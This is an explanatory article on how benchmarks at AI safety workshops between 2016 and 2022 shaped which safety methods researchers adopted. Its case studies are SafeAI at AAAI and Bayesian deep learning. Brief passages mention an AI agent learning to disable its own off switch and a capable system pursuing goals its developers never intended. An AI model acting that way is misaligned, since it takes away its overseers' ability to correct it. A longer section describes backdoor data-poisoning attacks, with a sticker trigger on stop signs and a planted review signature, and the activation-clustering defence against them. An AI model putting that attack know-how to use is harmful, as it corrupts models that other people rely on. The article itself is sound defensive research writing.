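# How Benchmark Choice in AI Safety Workshops Shaped Which Safety Methods Were Adopted

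## Workshops, benchmarks and the claim to be tested

In machine learning, a benchmark is a fixed dataset or task, paired with a score, that researchers use to compare methods. Between about 2016 and 2022, much of the work on making machine-learning systems safe and reliable appeared in a handful of workshops at the large AI conferences and in competitions that ran alongside them. Organisers and authors there settled on particular datasets and scores, and researchers still use some of the methods that did well on them.

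One criticism of those benchmark choices is that they pulled safety research toward problems that are easy to measure and away from alignment, the question of whether capable AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. This is plausible but hard to test, and no published study appears to isolate the effect of a workshop's benchmark on what researchers did next. The available evidence is indirect and consists of what people measured, which methods those measurements favoured, and where those methods later appeared.

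### Workshops, conferences and competitions

NeurIPS, ICML and AAAI are three of the main annual AI conferences. Their main programmes consist of finished, peer-reviewed papers published in permanent proceedings. A workshop is a smaller meeting on a single topic, attached to one of these conferences and usually lasting a day.

Applying to run a workshop takes little paperwork. In *Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2026*, Zamzmi, Ricci and colleagues (2026) ask organisers for a proposal of at most three pages, plus two pages about themselves. A successful team gets seven to nine hours of programme. The papers are "non-archival", meaning that they stay out of the proceedings, and the chairs want work in progress, not results already published elsewhere. These are the 2026 rules, and details change from year to year, but workshops have long required little effort and formality.

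Competition proposals have to meet a stricter standard than workshop proposals. The NeurIPS (2026) call for competitions allows eight pages and tells reviewers to examine the task, the data, the evaluation protocol and the baselines, which are the reference methods that entrants try to beat. Competition organisers must therefore defend their benchmark before anyone uses it. Workshop organisers have to explain their topic, speakers and the problems they hope to see solved, but the guidance does not require them to justify a dataset.

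This is why it is easy to set a convention at a workshop. Most of the people who work on a narrow topic are in one room, and if a dozen of them show results on the same dataset, newcomers will tend to use it too, even if nobody has argued that it was the right one. But non-archival papers earn little formal credit, so researchers only have to follow the convention once reviewers at the main conferences start to expect it.

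Four series matter most here.

| Workshop | Conference | Years | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Deep Learning | NeurIPS | from 2016 | Neural networks that represent their own uncertainty |
| SafeAI | AAAI | 2019 to 2023 | Safety engineering, ethically aligned design, regulation and standards |
| Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning | ICML | 2019 to 2021 | Unfamiliar inputs, confidence estimates, corrupted and hostile inputs |
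| ML Safety | NeurIPS | 2022 | Robustness, monitoring and alignment |

The NeurIPS workshop *Bayesian Deep Learning* started from the complaint that most modern deep-learning models cannot represent their uncertainty. SafeAI first met in Honolulu on 27 January 2019, with 22 papers. *SafeAI Workshop* (2019), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, a co-organiser, justified such meetings on the grounds that they embed safety in the wider field and give safety research somewhere to publish. The second reason had some force because SafeAI, unlike the NeurIPS workshops, published archival proceedings. Its fifth edition, in Washington in February 2023, drew 48 submissions, according to SafeAI (2023). The announcement for the July 2021 ICML workshop on Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning called it critical to create benchmark datasets and protocols for testing models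 under distribution shift (ICML, 2021).

### What the scores measure

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it meets in use. Suppose a model reads X-rays from one hospital's scanner and gets 95 of 100 right. At a second hospital, with a different scanner, it gets 80 of 100 right. The patients may be just as sick and the diseases the same; the fifteen extra errors come from the shift. (The numbers here and in the following examples are invented.)

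Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of flagging inputs that differ in kind from the model's training data. The organisers of ICML's *Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning* workshop gave the example of a network that classifies handwritten digits and assigns high confidence to a picture of a cat. A simple detector flags an input when the network's highest class probability falls below a threshold of, say, 0.7. Given two digits with top probabilities of 0.98 and 0.80, and two cats with 0.55 and 0.90, the detector flags the first cat and misses the second.

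A different threshold would give a different result, so researchers wanted a score that did not depend on picking one. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Here the cats are the positives, and the detector's score is one minus the top probability, which gives 0.45 and 0.10 for the cats and 0.02 and 0.20 for the digits. The cat has the higher score in three of the four possible cat-digit pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a user can't work out from a high AUROC where to set the threshold.

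Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. A model that makes 100 predictions at 80% confidence is well calibrated at that level if about 80 come true, and overconfident by 20 percentage points if 60 do. Calibration alone is a weak requirement, since a forecaster who gives the long-run average chance of rain every day is well calibrated but nearly useless.

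Two other scores reward calibration and informativeness together. Negative log-likelihood, or NLL, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what actually happened:

$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability given to the $i$-th outcome. When a model predicts a quantity such as a temperature, a probability density takes the place of $p_i$. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes. For yes-or-no events that comes to:

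$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)^2$$

Lower is better for both the Brier score and NLL, but the two can disagree about which model is better. Suppose two models forecast rain on ten days, and both favour the correct outcome on nine. The bold model gives the true outcome a probability of 0.99 on each of its nine good days and 0.001 on its bad one. The timid model gives it 0.6 on the good days and 0.4 on the bad one. The bold model has the better Brier score, 0.10 against 0.18, but the timid model has the better NLL, 0.55 against 0.70. This is because a single mistake adds at most 1 to the Brier sum, while its contribution to NLL grows without limit as the probability given to the true outcome approaches zero. Both scores are legitimate, but a workshop that chooses NLL will tend to favour methods that avoid rare, very confident mistakes.

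### How a benchmark could steer a field

A choice like that only matters if other researchers follow it. The usual account has four steps.

The pressure to use standard benchmarks begins with reviewers. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) describes a comment that almost every author in the field eventually receives: the method was not evaluated on dataset X. Authors learn to include dataset X in advance. As evidence, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues checked papers with more than 500 citations that proposed improvements to pretrained language models, and found that every one reported results on GLUE, a bundle of language-understanding tasks. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) argues that a researcher who insists on other criteria of success risks professional harm, and that colleagues may not recognise the work as a contribution at all.

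A benchmark that already has users is also easier to run, because it has loading scripts, published settings and trained models to start from. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, note that the field built software so that researchers could test an algorithm with minimal effort. A better test without such code has to be enough of an improvement to justify weeks of work.

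People then use rankings to decide where to put their effort, but rankings can depend heavily on which tasks are included. Dehghani and colleagues took more than 55 language models and the eight tasks of SuperGLUE, GLUE's harder successor, and recomputed the overall ranking for different selections of tasks. Across the 70 possible selections of four tasks, six different models came first, and there were nearly 60 different orderings of the top three. The researchers also note that seven of GLUE's eight tasks require a model to relate two or more pieces of text, which suits the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. They suggest that other equally sensible tasks might have encouraged different architectures, but this is conjecture. The experiment shows that the choice of tasks changes which model comes first, but it doesn't establish that researchers abandoned lower-ranked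 models as a result.

In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) reviewed about 100 publications critical of benchmarking and described how citations can make a test standard by accident. Developers introduce a benchmark together with a new model, the model becomes popular, and other researchers then cite and reuse the benchmark, though its makers may never have meant it as a standard. Eriksson and colleagues call this path dependence, in which early choices reinforce certain methods and goals and stifle those that do not fit the dominant tests. Their main example comes from Koch and Peterson, who observed that several older approaches, including support vector machines and Bayesian networks, faded quickly after deep learning took off around 2014. Koch and Peterson attribute this partly to benchmarks that reward accuracy, which deep networks can keep improving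 with more data and computing power. The older approaches could also have faded because deep learning simply worked better. And since Eriksson and colleagues collected only papers whose main subject was the faults of benchmarks, the number of critics in their review does not show how often the damage occurs.

There are clearer precedents for benchmarks steering research, mostly where someone intended them to. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) reports that the US standards agency NIST spent more than $6.5 million between 1993 and 1998 on a face-recognition challenge called FERET, to draw researchers to a technology the Department of Defense wanted. The same paper attributes the field's fixation on deep tree search in the 1960s to chess, because the technique won chess games.

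Koch and colleagues measured how concentrated dataset use was in 26,691 papers across 133 research tasks, using Papers With Code, a public catalogue that linked papers to the datasets they used. For each task they computed a Gini coefficient, which is 0 when researchers use all datasets equally and 1 when everybody uses the same one. The median across tasks was 0.60 by 2020. Using a regression that controls for the size and age of each task, they estimated that the coefficient had risen by 0.113 since 2015. Researchers also often borrowed datasets made for other tasks. Borrowed datasets accounted for 71.9% of dataset use in the median computer-vision community, compared with 27.4% in language processing. Work at the early safety workshops relied heavily on images, so it belonged to the part of the field where borrowing was most common.

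*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva et al., 2022) also found that benchmark use was uneven. Of 3,765 benchmarks in vision and language, only 51% had results from three or more points in time. The most popular 5% of vision datasets appeared in as many papers as the other 95%. The use of safety benchmarks looks uneven too. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogued 195 of them from 2018 to 2026 and placed just seven in the most popular tier.

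This evidence shows that researchers concentrate on a few benchmarks, but not whether that changes what they invent. Koch and colleagues write that providing empirical evidence that benchmarks let a few institutions shape the research agenda is beyond the scope of their paper. They also think some concentration is healthy, because a field needs shared benchmarks to tell whether it is making progress.

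### Two claims and their rivals

Critics of the safety workshops tend to make two claims together. The first is that the workshops' benchmarks changed which methods researchers developed and adopted. The second is that effort moved away from alignment. Either could be true without the other. A benchmark might redirect hundreds of researchers toward something useful. Or researchers might have chosen tractable, less relevant problems anyway, and the benchmarks only reflected a preference they already had.

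There are serious alternatives to the first claim. The most obvious is that workshops inherited their benchmarks through researchers' habits. *Machine Learning that Matters* (2012) found that 37% of the ICML papers it surveyed from 2011, long before any of these workshops, used data from the UCI archive, a public collection of mostly small datasets, and 23% used only UCI or synthetic data. Researchers who moved into safety brought their datasets with them, first from UCI and later from ImageNet, the large photograph collection that was central to computer vision in the 2010s.

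Computing power is another possible explanation. University groups with a few graphics cards will choose small images and small networks whatever the organisers say. Eriksson and colleagues cite a count in which industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021, so most academics could not have run safety experiments on the most capable systems even if a workshop had asked them to. Funding can also make a benchmark and a technology rise together without either causing the other, because a sponsor that wants the technology may pay for both the benchmark and the research, as with FERET. The winning methods may also have won because they were good. Finally, workshops select their audience, so a shared interest in uncertainty may explain both who attended and what they measured.

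Several kinds of evidence would help to separate these explanations. If habit is the explanation, a dataset should already have been popular before the workshop adopted it. If the workshop mattered, use of the dataset should jump afterwards, and by more than use of similar datasets that no workshop adopted. Cases where two reasonable benchmarks rank methods differently are especially useful. If a method wins on the workshop's benchmark, loses on an equally sensible one and spreads anyway, its spread is hard to explain by quality alone, though the method might just be easy to code. It would also help to find organisers who replaced their benchmark while budgets and hardware stayed the same, and to see whether the methods changed. The cleanest design would compare workshop proposals that were narrowly accepted with those that were narrowly rejected.

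The second claim needs more support than this, because it depends on what researchers would have done otherwise. Without the benchmark, a researcher who worked on detecting odd photographs might well have worked on classifying ordinary ones. In that case the benchmark diverted no work from alignment, and may have brought the researcher a little closer to it.

### What counts as adoption, and as relevance

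A method can spread in three senses, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others. The weakest sense is citation. Authors cite a method to build on it, to criticise it or because reviewers expect them to. Eriksson and colleagues warn policymakers not to rely on citation counts when judging benchmarks, partly because papers of interest to method developers gather far more citations than papers of interest to practitioners.

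Reuse in research code and baselines is the middle level. It is better evidence than the level below because it shows that someone has run the method, even if only to outperform it. However, this evidence weakens as code goes out of date. Solanke found that 137 of the 195 safety benchmarks in the catalogue had stale code repositories.

The highest level of adoption is use in deployed systems or engineering standards, where a failure has consequences. It is also the hardest to observe, since companies rarely publish which uncertainty estimate a product uses. A lack of public evidence is therefore only weak evidence that a method isn't used. Heavy citation doesn't show that it is used, because engineers building a braking system choose methods for different reasons than researchers who need a comparison for a paper.

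Researchers disagree at a more basic level about alignment relevance, meaning how far progress on a problem affects whether capable AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Many use "AI safety" to mean something much wider than alignment. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) counts any effort to reduce harm from AI as safety, including work on privacy and adversarial robustness, and surveys 210 benchmarks using that definition. Of these, 66% did not explicitly specify which risk they were meant to uncover. Without a stated risk, it is hard to judge whether a higher score would make a dangerous outcome less likely.

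Even on the narrow definition, reasonable people disagree about the workshop problems. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an influential 2016 research agenda, listed robustness to distribution shift among its five problems. The case for including it is clear, because a system that can't recognize unfamiliar situations may misread one and act with full confidence instead of stopping to ask a human. Good intentions built in by its developers will not help much then.

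The case against the workshop benchmarks is that the most worrying failures may not involve misreading. A capable system could recognise its situation perfectly, report well-calibrated probabilities and still pursue a goal its developers never intended, which an AUROC measured on photographs would not reveal. The benchmarks' apparent relevance therefore depends heavily on which failure one expects from advanced AI, and researchers disagreed about that before anyone chose a dataset.

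## SafeAI at AAAI: a safety workshop without a shared benchmark

SafeAI is a useful first case because its organisers did not tell authors what to measure. Authors chose their own datasets and metrics, so the workshop gives some idea of which ones safety researchers used by default.

### The organisers and what they asked for

The five founders, whom CEUR-WS's *Proceedings of the AAAI Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2019* (2019) names as editors, came from different kinds of institutions. Huáscar Espinoza worked at CEA LIST, a French public research institute, and Mauricio Castillo-Effen at the defence company Lockheed Martin. Xiaowei Huang of Liverpool and José Hernández-Orallo of Valencia were academics. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh was at Cambridge, whose Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) co-organised the event. A year later SafeAI gained three more organisers, including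 John McDermid of York and Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. By 2023 the organising and steering committees no longer included anyone from Cambridge, but Mallah and McDermid were still involved.

SafeAI's first call for papers posed eight questions and listed 18 topics, ranging from certification and runtime monitoring to corrigibility (whether a system lets people correct it or switch it off) and reward hacking (scoring well on an objective without doing what its designers wanted). "Evaluation platforms for AI safety" was one of the topics, but the call prescribed no dataset or metric. Authors could also submit position papers of two to four pages, so they didn't need to run an experiment.

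The workshop was deliberately broad. *The AAAI-20 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety* (Espinoza, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2020), the opening slides for the second edition, says that the field "must be voraciously interdisciplinary if it is to be useful" and warns that anyone could probably find harsh things to say about any paper in the room. Setting a common benchmark for such a workshop is hard, since an engineer who writes safety arguments for a regulator and a researcher who trains game-playing agents have no shared task to score.

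SafeAI stayed small. In 2019 it had twelve session papers, nine posters and one invited paper, for a total of 22. *The AAAI-21 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (SafeAI 2021)* (Espinoza, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2021) reports that the organisers accepted 13 full papers and 11 posters from 44 submissions that year. In 2023 the workshop had 17 full papers and 11 posters from 48 submissions, according to *The AAAI-2023 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (SafeAI-2023)* (Pedroza, Huang and colleagues, 2023).

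### What the 2019 authors tested on

The first edition is small enough to examine paper by paper. The sample is the twelve session papers in dblp's *SafeAI@AAAI 2019*, a bibliographic record of the proceedings, and excludes the posters and the invited paper. Each paper is coded by the data or task that its abstract or text describes, and a paper that used several kinds counts under each. Five of the twelve are uncoded because they could be judged only by their titles, which rarely show what was tested.

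One of the seven coded papers used small images. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018), which won the best-paper award, looked for tampered training data among handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews. The signs came from video shot from a moving car, so the paper also counts as using driving data.

Planning and control made up the largest group. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2019), in *Minimizing the Negative Side Effects of Planning with Reduced Models*, tested a planner on two benchmark planning problems and on electric-vehicle charging with real data from a university campus. *Enter the Matrix* (2017), by Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison, offers a simulation technique to keep learning agents from finding out how to disable their own off switch. The third paper, *Robust motion planning and safety benchmarking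 in human workspaces*, is about robots that have to move around people.

*DPatch* (2018) presents an attack on object detectors, the programs that locate things in a photograph. It gives a 40-by-40-pixel patch as an example of a small one, which is too large for the 32-by-32-pixel images in the popular small datasets.

The last two papers presented arguments but no experiments. In *Requirements Assurance in Machine Learning*, Banks and Ashmore treated training data as a statement of what a system is required to do and set out nine areas where engineers need confidence in it. *A Roadmap for Robust End-to-End Alignment* (Hoang, 2018), which is closely related to the session paper, divided alignment into subproblems and discussed how their solutions might combine.

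| Material | Papers (of 12) |
|---|---|
| Small image sets | 1 |
| Driving data | 1 (the same paper) |
| Planning and control tasks | 3 |
| Larger photographs | 1 |
| No experiment | 2 |
| Uncoded | 5 |

This suggests that safety researchers did not default to small images when they were free to choose. Even if all five uncoded papers had used such images, the total would be only half the sample, and that is very unlikely because one is a survey and two come from a session on automated driving. Researchers seem to have followed the habits of their subfields. Planners used planning problems, safety engineers wrote arguments, and people who worked on attacks used images.

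The dates support this. At least three of the seven coded papers had a public version before SafeAI's submission deadline of 5 November 2018, and Riedl and Harrison had posted theirs by March 2017, nearly two years before the first meeting. The workshop can hardly have caused choices that its authors had already made. It could still have influenced the mix through the papers it accepted, but the proceedings contain no information about rejected papers.

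Awards were another way to influence authors. CSER lists five candidates for the first award, and the winner was the only one about image or text classifiers. The others included Banks and Ashmore's paper and Peter Eckersley's argument that a highly general AI should not have a utility function, meaning a single numerical measure of how good each outcome is. One vote is little evidence of taste, though, and later winners varied. In 2020 SafeAI participants chose two papers from five candidates, one a benchmark of uncertainty estimates with safety-related metrics and the other on automated driving. The 2021 winner evaluated a crash predictor in a driving simulator. The workshop chairs voted in the next two years, choosing a paper on safe reinforcement learning in 2022 and an assessment of tools that verify robustness in 2023. Judging by their titles, half of these six winners are evaluations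 or comparisons, so people at SafeAI evidently valued benchmarking. But nothing in the later programmes suggests that any of the winners' tests became a workshop standard.

### How activation clustering works

The 2019 winner did spread. Chen and his co-authors at IBM Research wanted to detect backdoors, also called trojans, which are hidden behaviours planted in a model during training and activated by a particular trigger. In their main example, an attacker adds photographs of stop signs with a sticker resembling a yellow sticky note to the training data and labels them as speed limit signs. The trained network reads ordinary signs correctly, so standard tests don't detect the backdoor, but it reads any stop sign with such a sticker as a speed limit sign. The attacker can change some training examples and their labels but does not control the training process or the final model.

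The idea behind the defence is that the network gives a real speed-limit sign and a doctored stop sign the same label for different reasons, and that this difference should be detectable inside the network.

1. Train a network on the untrusted data.
2. Run every training example through it and record the activations of the last hidden layer, which are the numbers the network computes just before its answer.
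3. Sort these records by class, and compress each one to ten numbers with independent component analysis, a standard statistical technique.
4. Within each class, split the records into two groups with k-means, an algorithm that puts each point with the nearest group centre.
5. Decide whether either group is poisoned.

The fifth step is needed because k-means always returns two groups, even when the data is clean. The method that worked best was to remove a suspicious group, train a fresh network without it and see how that network classifies the removed examples. Chen and colleagues score the result as

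$$\text{ExRe} = \frac{l}{p}$$

where $l$ is the number of removed examples that the new network assigns to their given label, and $p$ is the number it assigns to the most common other class. A score below 1 suggests poison. In one test the removed group consisted of nines that the attackers had labelled as zeros. The new network classified 90% of it as nines and 1% as zeros, for a score of 0.01, while the score for a clean group of zeros was about 15.

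Retraining takes a lot of computation, so the team also tried two shortcuts. One compares the sizes of the groups, since poison tends to form a small group and clean classes split more evenly (70 to 30 at worst). The other is the silhouette score, which measures how well two groups fit the points. It was less reliable because two of the ten poisoned classes scored 0.09 and 0.10, within the clean classes' range of 0.07 to 0.11.

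### The tests and what they could show

The digits came from MNIST, a set of small greyscale images that has been a standard first test in machine learning for decades. The traffic signs came from the LISA dataset, and the team shrank them to 32 by 32 pixels and merged them into five classes. For text, they used a classifier of Rotten Tomatoes film reviews, with the made-up signature "travelerthehorse" as the trigger.

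They reported accuracy and the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged examples that are poisoned with the share of poisoned examples that the method flags. F1 matters because few examples are poisoned. If 10% of the data is poisoned, a detector that never flags anything is 90% accurate but has an F1 of zero.

With 10% poison in MNIST, activation clustering reached 99.97% accuracy and an F1 of 99.96%. It scored 100% on both measures for the traffic signs and the reviews. The team then tried to make it fail by merging sevens, eights and nines into one class, so that k-means might split the class by digit and miss the poison, but accuracy stayed at 99.9% or above. They also repaired the poisoned model by giving the poisoned examples their correct labels and continuing training. This took 14 passes through the relabeled examples, compared with 80 passes through the full data to retrain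 from scratch.

These numbers are impressive, but the tests were fairly easy. The only baseline, clustering the raw pixels, was 58.6% accurate at 10% poison but 90.8% accurate at 33%. A test that such a crude method nearly passes is weak evidence of how a better one would cope with a careful attacker. The triggers were also visible and always looked alike. For the traffic signs, the team couldn't plant a working backdoor with 10% poison or less, so the perfect scores there apply only to heavier poisoning. The lack of comparison with rival defences is easier to excuse, because the team believed its defence was the first that needed no trusted data.

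Chen and colleagues took both image datasets and the method of poisoning them from Gu and colleagues, who had demonstrated backdoors in digit and street-sign classifiers in 2017. The text classifier also came from earlier work. These data choices matter most for judging the workshop's influence, because a workshop can seem influential when its papers are only following existing practice.

### The method after the award

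Activation clustering became a standard baseline. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) describes it among the defences that inspect training data, and *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023) reuses it as a defence for models that process computer programs, a very different kind of data from handwritten digits.

Activation clustering did worse in later tests. It relies on poisoned and clean examples separating in a network's internal representation, and the 2021 survey notes that they don't separate well when the trigger is subtle, such as a single altered pixel in CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) compared sets of clean images with sets that also contained backdoor images. The silhouette scores of the two kinds overlapped so much that they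 were indistinguishable, and many clean sets looked more suspicious than the contaminated ones.

The second result is weaker evidence against the method than it seems, because those backdoors were vulnerabilities in normally trained networks, while Chen and colleagues designed their defence for attackers who poison the data. The result also relied on the silhouette score, a shortcut they had found less reliable than retraining. Still, the method did much worse outside the conditions of its first benchmark, and researchers kept including it. Baselines can stay in use because they are familiar and easy to run, even when nobody expects them to perform best.

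The method was easy to run because its code was public. The team had released it in IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source collection of attacks and defences, and the version of the paper dated 12 November 2018, more than two months before the award, already mentions the release. The method therefore first entered research software through the authors' employer. The prize may have brought it attention, but there is no good way to tell how much. The reuse shows adoption at the middle level, in research code and baselines, and none of these works reports the defence being used in a deployed product.

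Backdoors remained a subject at SafeAI, where three papers in 2023 covered backdoors or poisoned training data. By then, the NeurIPS competition track also had a trojan detection contest.

### Alignment papers at the same workshops

SafeAI included work on alignment. Besides Hoang's roadmap and the off-switch paper in 2019, its programmes featured a 2020 paper on whether debate between AI systems favours telling the truth, a 2021 paper on agents that can modify themselves and a 2022 invited talk on quantifying misalignment between agents. The first session in 2023 opened with two papers on reward learning, in which a system uses people's feedback to infer what they want. Stuart Russell of Berkeley co-wrote one of them, on learning from several teachers.

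These authors had no equivalent of MNIST. Chen and colleagues could take a dataset, an attack and a score from earlier papers and spend their time on the defence. Hoang had no score to improve, and it isn't obvious what one would look like for a research programme with many interdependent parts. Researchers who wanted to run experiments on unintended side effects could build their own test, as Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley did with SafeLife 1.0, a simulated environment that dblp lists under *SafeAI@AAAI 2020*. A year later, John Burden, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh, two of whom had founded SafeAI, presented experiments in SafeLife at the same workshop. SafeLife, which addressed a problem close to alignment, is the nearest thing in these programmes to a benchmark of the workshop's own.

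A rough count of titles also fits the idea that ready-made tests attract work. In 2019, 4 of the 22 papers were about attacks, poisoned data or robustness to altered inputs. In 2023, 11 of the 28 papers were about these topics, and two were about reward learning. The organisers asked almost the same eight questions in both years, so a change in what they requested can't explain the rise. A more likely reason is that adversarial machine learning was growing everywhere and had plenty of datasets and code available. However, the numbers are small, and reviewers' preferences could explain some of the difference.

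SafeAI is mostly evidence against the claim that workshop benchmarks influenced safety research. It had no common benchmark, and authors used the tests of their home fields. This conclusion does not extend to workshops whose organisers promoted particular datasets. But a critic who cites the use of small images at one of those workshops as evidence of influence has to show that they were more common there than in the authors' home fields.

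### The 2025 workshop on datasets and evaluators

On 3 March 2025 AAAI hosted a separate workshop, Datasets and Evaluators for AI Safety, devoted entirely to benchmarks, which had previously been one topic among 18. The available account is by MLCommons, an industry consortium that has an interest in promoting benchmarks because it produces them. Its president, Peter Mattson, presented AILuminate, which evaluates AI systems across 12 kinds of hazard, as a possible basis for industry-wide standards. Participants also discussed Croissant, a shared vocabulary for describing datasets, which makes datasets easier to find and results easier to reproduce.

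The speakers did not agree that better tests would be enough. Panellists thought that fixed evaluations work poorly for modern systems, whose indirect harms may only emerge in use. They wanted safety metrics to change as models do, which would make it harder to compare models from different years. Virginia Dignum made a more basic objection to the choice of harms, arguing that too much attention to speculative future risks could draw effort away from bias and fairness today. Her concern is nearly the opposite of the complaint that safety benchmarks neglect alignment.

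## Bayesian deep learning: small regression datasets against retinal scans

Unlike researchers at SafeAI, those at the NeurIPS workshop on Bayesian Deep Learning shared a benchmark, a group of small datasets known by the name of their archive, UCI. In 2019 a team from Oxford used the workshop to argue that those datasets were pushing the field toward the wrong methods, and offered a replacement made from photographs of human retinas. We can therefore check the team's argument against numbers and see whether researchers switched.

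### Three ways to get uncertainty from a network

An ordinary neural network learns a single value for each of its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. A Bayesian neural network instead learns a probability distribution over the weights, called the posterior, which gives more probability to weights that fit the training data and seemed plausible before training. The network averages the predictions from many settings of the weights, and the result is less certain where those predictions differ.

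Computing the exact posterior is infeasible for any network of useful size, so researchers approximate it. Mean-field variational inference gives each weight its own bell curve and treats the weights as independent of each other. Training adjusts the curves to maximise

$$\mathcal{L}(q)=\mathbb{E}_{q}[\ln p(D\mid w)]-\text{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\big)$$

Here $w$ is the weights, $D$ the training data, $q$ the bell curves and $p(w)$ the prior, the distribution the researcher assumed before seeing any data. The expectation rewards weights that explain the data. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is a penalty that grows as the curves move away from the prior. Every weight now needs a mean and a width, so the number of parameters doubles.

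Monte Carlo dropout is much easier to add. Dropout, a common training technique, randomly switches off some of a network's units at each step so that the network does not rely on any one of them. Programmers normally turn it off after training, but Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed leaving it on and running the same input through the network many times, with different units switched off each time. They showed that under certain conditions this is also a form of variational inference.

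A deep ensemble is simpler still. It averages the predictions of several networks trained from different random starting points. The drawback is that training five networks takes five times as much computation as training one.

### The UCI test

José Miguel Hernández-Lobato and Ryan Adams set the convention in 2015, when they tested a new Bayesian method on ten regression datasets, where the task is to predict a quantity. One has 506 examples and is used to predict house prices in Boston from 13 facts about each area. Another has 1,030 samples of concrete and is used to predict their strength, and the smallest covers 308 yacht hulls. Apart from a large dataset of songs with 90 inputs, the datasets have between 4 and 16 inputs each.

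The standard network has one hidden layer of 50 units, or 100 for the two largest datasets. Researchers hold out a random 10% of the data for testing and repeat this 20 times on most datasets. They report the average error and the log-likelihood, which is NLL with the sign reversed, so higher is better. *On the Importance of Strong Baselines in Bayesian Deep Learning* (Mukhoti, Stenetorp and Gal, 2018) explains that log-likelihood is appealing because it measures the quality of a model's uncertainty as well as the size of its errors.

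The workshop, which first met in 2016, inherited this convention. Not all of its organisers were attached to it. The NeurIPS page for the 2019 workshop lists both Hernández-Lobato and Gal, by then a critic of UCI, as organisers. NeurIPS had announced that the main theme of the 2018 workshop would be real-world applications and what practitioners need from research, but the topics also included deep learning with small data, for which UCI is a reasonable test.

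### The retinal benchmark

*A Systematic Comparison of Bayesian Deep Learning Robustness in Diabetic Retinopathy Tasks* (Filos, Farquhar and colleagues, 2019) proposed retinal scans as the replacement, and the workshop gave it a spotlight talk. Diabetic retinopathy is a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. The scans came from a 2015 competition on Kaggle, a website for data-science contests, with 35,126 images for training and 53,576 for testing. Specialists had graded each image from 0 (healthy) to 4, and the team converted the grades to a yes-or-no label by counting grade 2 and above as sight-threatening.

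The benchmark imitates a clinic in which a program handles the clear cases and refers the others to a doctor. For each image, the method produces several predictions and averages them into a single probability of disease $p$. The program then computes the entropy

$$H=-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

and refers the images with the highest values. Suppose five predictions for one scan are 0.1, 0.9, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.5. Their average is 0.5, which gives the maximum entropy of 0.69, so the scan goes to a doctor. If all five were 0.05, the entropy would be 0.20 and the program would probably keep the case. Filos and colleagues scored each method only on the images it kept. A method with useful uncertainty estimates should therefore do better as it refers more.

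The researchers trained nine models per method, with about 2.5 million parameters each. They made the mean-field network narrower to keep it to that size, because each of its weights needs two numbers. They also tested the models on images from India, which came from a different population and were taken with different equipment. The table gives AUROC as a percentage, and "half referred" means that the program kept the 50% of images with the lowest entropy.

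| Method | Accuracy, none referred | Accuracy, half referred | AUROC, half referred | Accuracy, half referred, India | AUROC, half referred, India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of dropout networks | 85.3 | 92.4 | 88.1 | 87.1 | 82.3 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 84.5 | 91.3 | 87.8 | 84.1 | 79.9 |
| Deep ensemble | 84.6 | 89.9 | 87.2 | 84.3 | 80.8 |
| Mean-field inference | 84.3 | 88.1 | 86.6 | 81.1 | 77.8 |
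| Ordinary network | 84.2 | 86.1 | 84.9 | 77.5 | 76.3 |
| Random referral | 84.2 | 84.8 | 81.8 | 76.9 | 74.1 |

When no images are referred, the methods are nearly equal, so the differences that appear with referral come mostly from their uncertainty estimates. The models were not very good. Only 19.2% of the test images show sight-threatening disease, so a program that called every image healthy would be 80.8% accurate.

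Once half the images were referred, mean-field inference did worse than dropout and ensembles on every measure, but it still beat the ordinary network. On the original test set, dropout led mean-field inference by only 1.2 points in AUROC, which could easily be chance because each score has a standard error of 1.1. The accuracy gap of 3.2 points is about two and a half times its standard error. The clearest difference is on the Indian images, where a 2.1-point gap in AUROC is more than six times its standard error.

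### The case that UCI distorted research

Filos and colleagues argued that UCI's position as the main benchmark had a "distorting effect on research". Deep learning has succeeded most on large, high-dimensional data. One of their retinal images contains 786,432 numbers, while a typical UCI example has fewer than 17. If researchers need UCI results to get published, they will tend to work on methods that suit tiny networks. Their complaint is about scale and practical use and has little to do with alignment.

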